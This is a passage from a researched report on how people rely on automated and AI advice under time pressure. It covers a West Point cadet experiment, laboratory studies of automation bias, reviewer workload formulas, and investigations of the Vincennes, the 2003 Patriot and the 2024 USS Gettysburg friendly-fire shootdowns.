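Three years later, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. This analysis, unlike the earlier one, separated right advice from wrong.

Cadets switched their answers less often than civilians, at a rate of 0.065 against 0.116. The paper's descriptive tables give much higher rates, 0.14 and 0.23, for what appears to be the same measure, and the paper does not explain the difference. Rounds without advice cannot account for it, because the tables already exclude them, and including them would lower the rates only to about 0.12 and 0.20. Cadets switched roughly 40 per cent less often than civilians on either set of figures, so the comparison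 is more reliable than the absolute rates.

The cadets also paid more attention than the matched civilians to how well tested the adviser was. Cadets switched at a rate of 0.085 when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and 0.046 when it described the adviser as still in testing, while the civilians responded almost identically to both descriptions. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

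Kahn and colleagues measured bias using only the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough to check the AI's answer. Civilians switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of these rounds and cadets in 3.9 per cent. These percentages understate the risk because, judging by the number of rounds counted, they include rounds in which the AI was right. A second analysis covered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice accuracy, background in AI and attitudes to it. The estimated chance of following the wrong advice was 18.2 per cent for civilians (95 per cent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3 per cent for cadets (4.4 to 12.1).

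The cause of the gap is less clear. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. For someone who is guessing, switching to follow advice may be sensible. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, and cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times in all.

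Another difficulty is that the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That argument supports comparing the groups' skill at the task more than comparing their reliance on AI, which may well have changed in three years. The groups also differed in nationality and sex. The civilians came from nine countries, and 72 per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians.

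Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the AI explanation, because background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap between the groups remained after adjustment for it. Other differences, such as the cadets' skill at the task or how seriously they took it, may matter more.

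Cadets are also not serving operators. They answered a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, for a small amount of course credit, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because respondents could reconsider only when they received advice. It is useful evidence that a military sample can resist wrong advice better than civilians do, but it does not give an error rate for an air defence crew.

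### Rejecting advice that is right

Operators can also rely on a machine too little. Parasuraman and Riley call this neglect of helpful automation "disuse" and call over-reliance "misuse". Algorithm aversion is one cause of disuse. Kahn and colleagues count the USS *Vincennes* disaster of 1988 as an example. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output, but Cummings blames the display.

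In the West Point study, aversion looks far more common than bias. Civilians rejected correct advice in 45.1 per cent of rounds and cadets in 44.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to take correct advice.

The underlying counts make this doubtful. Cadets "rejected" correct advice 229 times in 516 rounds. The AI was right in only about half of the 516, so taken literally, cadets turned down nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The study probably counted advice as followed only when a respondent changed an answer. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would be recorded as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in a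 first answer.

The experiment has a deeper problem as a test of aversion, because the advice was not reliably better than the respondents' own judgement. Whatever respondents were told about its testing, the AI chose correctly between two answers in only half the rounds, which is no better than chance. Cadets who were right 77 per cent of the time in practice would have done well to ignore it. Respondents could not know this, so their choices show how they react to a description of an adviser, not whether people can match their reliance to a machine's actual accuracy.

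Warning operators to trust machines less mostly shifts their criterion, so they reject more right advice along with the wrong. The price depends on how accurate the machine is. Suppose a machine gives N recommendations, a share r of them right, and a warning lowers the operator's chance of accepting any recommendation by an amount d. Then

extra wrong recommendations rejected = N × (1 − r) × d,

extra right recommendations rejected = N × r × d.

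An operator who becomes equally suspicious of all recommendations rejects r / (1 − r) additional right ones for each additional wrong one, where r is the share that are right. The aid in the flight simulator gave 94 instructions, of which 88 were right, so the ratio is about 15 to 1. For a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, it is 99 to 1. Blanket suspicion is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation is worse than rejecting a right one by at least the same ratio, so it becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. That condition may be met when the recommendation is to fire on a possible airliner and the battery can wait, but suspicion is much harder to justify when a missile is approaching.

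In the simulator, participants without an aid avoided nearly all the omission errors, but they made about five fewer correct responses per 100 events than the group that had one.

It helps operators to become more suspicious when the advice is wrong. While the aid was right in the first life-support experiment, the participants who later caught its error spent no longer on each reading than those who missed it. They slowed down only when the readings contradicted the diagnosis.

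### When errors read as well as correct answers

Language models make contradictions harder to notice. Kahn and colleagues observe that current AI systems often err by producing plausible but false outputs. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a model that cites a nonexistent article and attributes it to a real author or journal. They also note that Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers generated by ChatGPT because so many contained subtle errors.

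In the flight simulator, participants could check an instruction against a gauge beside it. An operator reading a language model's summary of intelligence reports may have nothing similar to check it against. A wrong summary can be as well organised as a correct one and include details that appear to support it. Reading those details carefully may feel like checking, but they come from the same source as the claim. An operator could therefore read attentively without looking at any independent evidence, which, of the three mechanisms, is a case of not looking.

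A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the designs that best reduce automation bias encourage users to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people with little background in AI. Adding a fluent explanation to a fluent answer may therefore make automation bias worse.

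The aircraft experiments cannot show how often military users would accept a language model's errors. Their AI adviser gave a one-line identification that respondents could compare with a picture, and in the easier rounds the picture contained enough detail to show whether the identification was right. Checking a language model's summary takes much longer than looking at a wing or a gauge, because the operator has to open the reports behind the summary and compare them with it.

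## What does time pressure do to checking?

Checking takes time that an operator may not have. The time available depends on the threat and on how many other cases are waiting for the same person.

### The speed-accuracy trade-off

In the standard model of judgement, a person adds up small, noisy pieces of evidence and answers once the total favours one option strongly enough. Waiting for a stronger total takes longer but makes the answer more likely to be right, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A deadline forces the person to choose based on whatever evidence has built up so far.

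If each second brings equally good and independent evidence, sensitivity grows with the square root of the time:

d′ = k × √t,

where d′ is sensitivity in standard deviations, t is the viewing time and k depends on how informative each second is. The watcher in the earlier base-rate example, with a sensitivity of 2, was right in 84 per cent of cases when half were signals. With a quarter of the time, sensitivity would fall to 1 and accuracy to 69 per cent. Extra time helps only while it brings new evidence. An ambiguous track does not become clearer because someone stares at it, but it may if the aircraft turns or its pilot answers a radio call.

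Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to find a gun or knife in an X-ray image of a bag. Participants used a mouse to uncover the image a small area at a time. Cutting the limit from 10 to 5 seconds lowered accuracy from 90.4 to 83.7 per cent and sensitivity from 2.81 to 1.96. The square-root rule predicts a sensitivity of 1.99 at the 5-second limit, but the close match is partly luck, because participants often answered before time ran out.

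The shorter limit raised misses more than false alarms. A bag counted as clear if the participant did not answer in time, which may explain part of the difference. Under veto control, failing to answer in time also counts as a decision.

### What people drop first

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues) lists three common ways people cope with a deadline. They work faster, give less attention to the information they consider least important, and ignore some information altogether. They also tend to stick to one way of solving the problem, even a poor one.

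In the luggage experiment, seven in ten weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, participants found weapons equally well wherever they were. With 5 seconds, their accuracy was 4.8 percentage points lower for weapons in the less likely places, and they uncovered less of a bag before declaring it clear.

An air defence operator in a hurry may sensibly give speed and heading priority over secondary cues and cross-checks, such as whether an aircraft is following a civil air route or what another unit's radar shows. But these may be the only evidence that distinguishes an airliner from an attacker. Operators also have less time to consider alternative explanations, because they have to think of one and then work out what would distinguish it from their first explanation.

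Confirmation bias makes an operator's first judgement harder to correct. It is the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and to read ambiguous evidence as support for it. Suppose 90 per cent of attackers fly towards the battery, but so do 60 per cent of airliners on a nearby route. Seeing an aircraft approach should raise the odds of an attack by a factor of only 1.5. If 5 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of airliners are climbing, seeing a climb should cut the odds to a tenth of what they were. An operator who has already decided the track is hostile may count the approach as confirmation and never check whether the aircraft is climbing.

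Stress adds to the problem. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of AI in ambulance services, cites research in which stressed people paid less attention to context and thought less flexibly. They may also delay a decision or reject a correct solution, so stress does not always make an operator rely more on the machine. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) reports that high stress can shift people from deliberate to intuitive judgement, including when they decide whether to rely on automation.

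### When experts can trust a first impression

Intuitive judgement can be very good. The psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders seldom compared options before acting, and he called their method recognition-primed decision-making. The expert first recognises the situation as a familiar type, and so knows which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are sensible and how to respond typically. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out the response, then acts if it would work, and otherwise adjusts it or considers the next one. The expert therefore takes the first workable option rather than searching for the best.

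Relying on pattern recognition works well when familiar patterns are reliable and the expert has time to notice a broken expectation. In one of Klein's cases, a fire lieutenant led a crew into a house with what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. Water had little effect on it, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant ordered everyone out shortly before the floor collapsed into the basement, where the main fire was.

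The same process misleads operators when an unusual case resembles a common one. They may explain away a detail that does not fit, or have to act before events can contradict what they expect. Imagining the response does not expose a wrong identification, because an interception would work just as well against an airliner. If the combat system has already labeled a track as a missile, the operator may start from the response to a missile and never independently match the track to a pattern.

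Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for documenting the errors of intuition, to establish when intuition can be trusted. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues. They warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel sure of one when neither condition holds.

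Some air defence tasks can meet both conditions. A ballistic missile's path follows physical laws, and a simulator can show a crew hundreds of examples and give the right answer after each. Identifying an ambiguous aircraft in combat meets them poorly. An enemy may imitate harmless traffic, real engagements are rare, and a crew that holds fire may never learn what the aircraft was. Exercises provide practice and feedback, but they teach the patterns their designers expected.

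Crews have even less chance to develop an intuition for when the machine is wrong, because its errors are rare and many emerge only after an investigation, if at all. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others without knowing which are which. A crew could be expert at reading tracks and still have no reliable sense of when the computer is wrong.

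### Deadlines and imperfect decision aids

*Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of reliance on AI, says there is "robust" evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. The evidence that time pressure makes people accept more of a machine's errors is weaker.

Several experiments have found that people rely more on automation under time pressure. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Time pressure made them depend more on the aid, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Boussemart and colleagues had 16 people, mostly students, assign missiles to strike missions. In one condition, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with 90 seconds left. The reversal doubled the odds of using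 an automated planner (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), with no significant change in performance. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the planner but had been under too much pressure to think clearly.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer without a time limit. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Hua and colleagues looked separately at the cases the system got wrong.

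| Viewing time | Changed their answer | Final accuracy, all pairs | Relative fall in accuracy after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 17.7% | 77.6% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 17.0% | 79.3% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 14.8% | 79.8% | 31.1% |

Participants changed their answers more often when they had less time to look. Part of the reason is that their first answers were worse, so they disagreed with the system more often. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean they became more deferential. Wrong advice appeared to do more harm after 2 or 5 seconds than after 10, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to tell whether the difference was real. At every viewing time, people using the system did worse than the system would have done alone.

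Results from experienced professionals were similarly mixed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), participants gave the estimate a weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Yet they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one when the AI's estimate was wrong equally often in each condition, in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7 per cent).

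Those 19 errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value, against 19.4 without it. With so few cases, the difference is only suggestive. Some changes may also reflect ordinary variation between two estimates made two weeks apart. The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often people followed wrong advice.

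Other experiments found no increase in reliance. The luggage screeners in the study by Rieger and colleagues also had an aid for half their trials, and they relied on it no more with 5 seconds than with 10. They had little reason to rely on it more, since the aid was right 85 per cent of the time and they scored 88.3 per cent without it. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier experiments had used much tighter deadlines. People under time pressure may therefore rely on a machine mainly when it is clearly more accurate than their own hurried guess.

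More time does not always help people use advice well. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who deliberated longer were better at resisting wrong AI advice but also rejected more right advice. When the stakes were higher, those who deliberated longer tended to accept more wrong advice. Participants chose how long to take, so difficult cases may have caused both the longer deliberation and the errors. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's.

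It may matter whether people have time before or after the advice arrives. *From 911 to Hospital* cites studies in which people relied on AI more when they had little time to look at a case before seeing the advice, and accepted it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. Presenting advice first can still be attractive under a deadline. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reports an experiment where this order produced faster answers than the alternatives, with similar accuracy.

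Military evidence is scarce. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 Belgian cadets and officers decide on simulated drone strikes within 4 or 15 seconds, with and without AI advice. They report that the deadline did not affect how often participants attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible with 4 seconds than with 15 (70.8 against 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100). The paper does not report how often participants noticed bad advice. Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024) on assigning unmanned vehicles to missions, in which participants detected fewer of the machine's errors with 12 seconds than with 25.

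Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, studied a task closer to approving a target. Forty military aircrew flew a simulated jet at low altitude while judging target proposals from accompanying drones. Each proposal stated where a target lay in relation to a reference point on a display, and half were false. Participants had ten seconds to accept or reject each one. At first they took nearly eight seconds on average and got about half wrong, no better than guessing. A 45-minute practice session cut the error rate to 25 per cent among those who took it, so the deadline was not the only obstacle. Hurault and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so the effect of the limit itself remains unknown.

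### One operator, several systems

Even a generous deadline can leave an operator little time if several systems need attention at once. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) divided the resulting delay into three parts. A system first waits for the operator to notice that it needs help, which they call waiting due to lost situation awareness. It then waits in a queue while the operator finishes with another system. Finally, it waits while the operator works out what is wrong, decides what to do and enters a command.

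An older formula for the number of robots one person can control left out the first two delays. Mitchell and colleagues added them:

number of systems = NT / (IT + WQ + WS) + 1.

Here NT is how long a system can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, IT is the time the operator spends on it, WQ is the time it waits in the queue, and WS is the time it waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs attention. Suppose a drone can run alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. If no drone has to wait, the formula gives a limit of six drones. If each drone also waits one minute in the queue and two minutes for the operator to notice, the limit falls to three.

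Mitchell and colleagues tested these ideas with 12 people, most of them military officers or officer trainees. Each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and the other with 13. Drones waited mostly because operators had not realised they needed attention. This loss of situation awareness accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the slower session and 72 per cent in the faster one. Queuing while the operator dealt with other drones rose from 5 to 11 per cent. Faster decisions would therefore have removed little of the delay.

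Participants with more of this waiting also had much lower performance scores (a correlation of −0.89). The correlation somewhat overstates the link, because a missed target both added waiting time and lowered the score. The wrong strikes are stronger evidence. When a target came off the strike list during a session, the operator received a message with an audible alert. Participants between them still destroyed one such target in the slower session and seven in the faster one. Each person nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the slower session and three in the faster one, so the rate rose from about 4 to 19 per cent.

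Queues also grow faster than workload. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait for one operator is

wait = S × u / (1 − u),

where S is the average time a case takes and u is the share of the operator's time already in use. With 30-second cases, the average wait is 30 seconds for an operator who is busy half the time, 70 seconds at 70 per cent and four and a half minutes at 90 per cent. Even the first of these is longer than Patriot's veto window. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research that puts the limit for interaction at 70 per cent of operating time.

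### How many reviewers does a day's work need?

The same limit helps to show what careful review costs. Suppose a decision-support system produces 1,000 target recommendations in 24 hours and two people must review each one. The number of reviewers on duty at any moment is

reviewers = (recommendations × reviews of each × minutes per review) / (1,440 × 0.7),

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day and 0.7 is the share of their time that reviewers can spend on reviews.

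| Time per review | Total reviewing time | Reviewers on duty at once | Eight-hour shifts to fill each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 333 hours | 20 | 60 |
| 1 minute | 33 hours | 2 | 6 |
| 20 seconds | 11 hours | 2 | 6 |

If each review takes 20 seconds, one person could do them all, but the two-person rule requires a second. Those two could spend a minute on each recommendation without exceeding the limit. If recommendations arrive at an even rate, the workload therefore does not force them to review each one in 20 seconds, the time press reports have given for some reviews in Gaza. Ten-minute reviews would need ten times as many people. Twenty seconds is enough to look at a summary, but hardly enough to open the reports behind it.

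Recommendations seldom arrive evenly. If half of them come within four hours, the same two reviewers have about 20 seconds for each, and ten-minute reviews would need 60 people on duty at once. When the pace is highest, a headquarters that staffs for the daily average must let recommendations wait, drop some or accept shorter reviews.

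## What went wrong when crews fired on the wrong aircraft?

US air defence crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, and another F/A-18 in 2024. After a shootdown, investigators have to reconstruct what the crew could see and for how long, which a researcher running an experiment would decide in advance. They use recorded data where it exists and otherwise rely on what witnesses remember.

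### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation for the US Department of Defense's official account, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, consoles and missiles. Investigators could compare its data tapes with what the crew remembered.

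The airliner took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The *Vincennes* was already in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of its two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew worked at consoles. The missile hit about seven minutes after the first radar contact. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible air threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the boats.

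The first of the crew's two main mistakes was to identify the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. Any aircraft can send a Mode III IFF reply, but Mode II is military, and the airliner had no equipment for it. The identification supervisor's IFF device briefly showed a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The device listened for replies from a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand as an aircraft moved. The supervisor had left it set near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Investigators thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried signals unusually far. Aegis never attached the code to the airliner's track.

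After someone announced an F-14, the crew treated weak evidence as confirmation. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, but the investigators thought its pilots were probably too busy climbing to monitor the distress frequency. The warnings were also unclear about which aircraft they were meant for. The airliner was about three miles from the centre of its air corridor, which Rogers considered unusual. The corridor was 20 miles wide, but one of the large screens showed it as a single line, so an aircraft well inside it could look off course.

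Recent experience also suggested that the aircraft was military. US ships in the area had challenged aircraft 150 times in the previous month, and only two of those challenges were to commercial flights. But one officer stood up and called out that this might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

The second mistake was believing that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The tapes show that it climbed throughout the flight. The table compares the recorded altitudes with those several operators later remembered.

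| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | Altitude an operator recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The large screens that Rogers and his advisers used could not show live altitude. Individual consoles had a small readout that listed course, speed, range, other figures and altitude, but not how fast altitude was changing. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember an earlier number and compare it with the current one.

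Investigators suggested several reasons for the reports of a descent. The operator who made most of them may have called out only the falling range, which others mistook for altitude, or may have confused the two figures on the readout. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already believe. Some of the later testimony may reflect faulty memory. One witness recalled a figure of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

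Another possible cause is a change of track number. The ships' shared data link first listed the airliner as track 4474 and then as 4131. Within about two minutes of the launch, an operator on the *Vincennes* briefly selected 4474 and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away. Some later accounts propose that the crew's reports of a descent came from that second aircraft's data. Investigators found that the link had never assigned 4131 to two aircraft at once, which rules out one kind of computer mix-up, but an operator could still have selected the old number and read the wrong aircraft's figures.

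Rogers's air defence adviser could have checked the reports of a descent against the readout on his console. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that a glance at it would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser passed on the reports without looking, and later explained that he had "no reason to doubt" the people making them. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it harmless.

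Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the mistake probably wasn't decisive because, whatever its altitude, an unidentified aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings.

### Did the crew reject correct data?

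Kahn and colleagues count the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion and say that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a similar account, but Kahn co-wrote it, so it is not independent support.

The US Department of Defense investigation contradicts part of this account. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The first label on the track was "unknown, assumed enemy", and an operator later tagged it as an F-14. Aegis recorded the correct altitude and IFF code, but these weren't enough to identify the aircraft, because military aircraft can also send Mode III and an attacker can climb.

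The crew's behaviour does not fit algorithm aversion well either. The adviser did not look at the altitude readout, and the operator who reported a descent either misread the readout or did not take it in. These are failures of attention like those in the life-support experiments. Kahn and colleagues have a point about the value of the system's data, since Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on those data alone.

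Poor display design explains more of the error, but not all of it. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that leaked findings blamed the crew rather than the equipment. The published investigation was less one-sided. It found that Aegis had worked as designed, but recommended reconsidering the design of the large screens so that they could show altitude. It also asked the Navy to find a way to make the IFF device follow a selected track automatically. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and the Navy later developed a decision-support display for this kind of situation. Still, the correct altitude was available on the consoles, and several operators had read it accurately earlier in the flight. A better display would have made the error easier to catch, but only if someone looked at it.

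*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, argues that when armed forces buy software, designers usually set a system's requirements before its operators have tried it. If operators find a display confusing late in development, changing it is slow and expensive. This helps explain why a weakness like the missing altitude trend can survive until a system is in service, but it cannot establish that earlier testing would have revealed the missing trend.

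### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, so the battery seemed to be under attack. As Hawley notes, the rules at the time allowed the battery to fire in self-defence.

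British military investigators reported that the battery received no IFF reply and that its crew had about a minute to decide. They thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But waiting is hard to justify when the screen shows a missile coming straight at the battery.

A second shootdown followed in April, when a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Commanders had changed procedures after the loss of the Tornado to give themselves "a second look" before any launch. Hawley's account explains how the new arrangement failed:

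1. Crews put their launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. Patriot could still select a target, but it could not fire until a launcher was ready.
2. Electromagnetic interference created a false track, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile.
3. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The director only wanted the batteries to prepare.
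4. The crews obeyed. Standby had been the only thing preventing a launch, so the first available launcher fired automatically.
5. The interceptor flew towards the reported missile and switched on its own seeker. There was no missile to find, but the seeker detected the F/A-18 and the interceptor hit it.

Standby had in effect turned veto control into makeshift consent control, because nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. But the order to make one ready, which gave consent, sounded like an order to prepare. According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or, under pressure, forgot what this meant. A director who doubted the track could have given the same order, expecting to decide later whether to fire. Knowing the batteries' mode would have exposed this mistake before launch, though it would not have shown that the track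 was false.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director and concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after the missile launched. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. He thinks the crews in both shootdowns did what their training and commanders had encouraged them to do. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain it had engaged an F/A-18, since Patriot had indicated that a ballistic missile was coming.

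Hawley was not a neutral observer, because he had been warning the Army about Patriot's automatic mode for years. But he had set out his concerns before the shootdowns, in a 1992 working paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team afterwards told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". The Army later changed how it trained crews to question the system.

CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved engaging a misidentified track. Putting a person in charge of each launch therefore would not have been enough to prevent these errors. Army training had encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system.

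### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* while the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking US ships with drones and missiles. The first crew ejected before the missile hit their aircraft. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

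The Navy published its investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Marine Corps Times reports that the crew had labelled both jets "unknown" rather than "friendly", and that observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had landed.

A working IFF system should have identified the jets. It had failed repeatedly during the deployment, but the operators on watch did not know that it was faulty at the time. This mattered because a missing reply means much less when the equipment is broken. The odds that an aircraft is hostile after it fails to reply are

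odds after = odds before × P(no reply if hostile) / P(no reply if friendly).

As an invented example, suppose that hostile aircraft never send a valid reply and a working system receives one from 95 per cent of friendly aircraft. Silence then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 20. If a fault means that replies from only 20 per cent of friendly aircraft appear on the screen, silence multiplies the odds by just 1.25. An operator who starts with even odds and does not know about the fault would be 95 per cent sure that a silent aircraft was hostile, although the correct probability would be 56 per cent. Treating silence as a sign that an aircraft is hostile is sensible when the system works, but it can become dangerous when nobody reports a fault. A 1991 Navy training document quoted by CSET warned that IFF equipment might be faulty, but it also told crews who were short of time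 to assume that a contact without the correct reply was an enemy.

Link 16, which ships and aircraft use to share tracks and positions, had also been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. TWZ reports that the ship had limited its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and lifted the limits shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the IFF system and Link 16 were working, along with distractions on watch.

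Others in the strike group had information that could have helped. As the *Gettysburg* fired, the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. A voice on the radio then called, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times reports that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The *Gettysburg* launched both missiles within about a minute, so an immediate order might have prevented the second launch. According to TWZ, people on the ship also ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The published accounts do not report how long the crew had before the first shot.

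The *Gettysburg* had operated with the carrier strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and it took no part in planning the mission from which the jets were returning. The air wing's air defence briefing did not reach every unit. If the crew had understood the flight plan better, it might have questioned its belief that all the jets had landed.

The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the mistake to too little joint training, a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, but doesn't mention the equipment. Yet Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis. Contractors had repaired some of the software, but work on the remaining problems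 was still under way. These repairs should make correct identification more likely, but crews will still need to know when the equipment is faulty.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

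Petrov had a strong reason to doubt the warning, which showed only five missiles, because he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds. He also had an engineering background and knew that the satellite system was new and might be unreliable. The *Vincennes* crew, by contrast, expected an attack because intelligence had warned of one that weekend and the ship was already in a battle.

He also had evidence from ground radars, which would detect real missiles once they rose above the horizon and which later showed nothing. The radars worked differently from the satellites, so the sunlight that caused the false alarm would not affect them. On the *Vincennes*, several people repeated the report of a descent, but they may all have been relying on the same mistaken operator.

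Petrov's job also made caution easier. He did not control any weapons; his task was to assess the warning and report it. If he did nothing, no missile would launch. Ballistic missiles from the United States would take close to half an hour to arrive, which left some time for others to check. But a ship's captain who waits may lose the last chance to stop an incoming missile.

This makes Petrov a poor model for someone who has seconds to approve a missile launch. In later interviews he said that he had not been certain the alarm was false and had put the odds at about even. If the attack had been real, his decision would have delayed the Soviet response. His case is better evidence for giving operators independent sensors and a safe way to wait than for telling them to trust their instincts.

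### Judging a decision after the outcome is known
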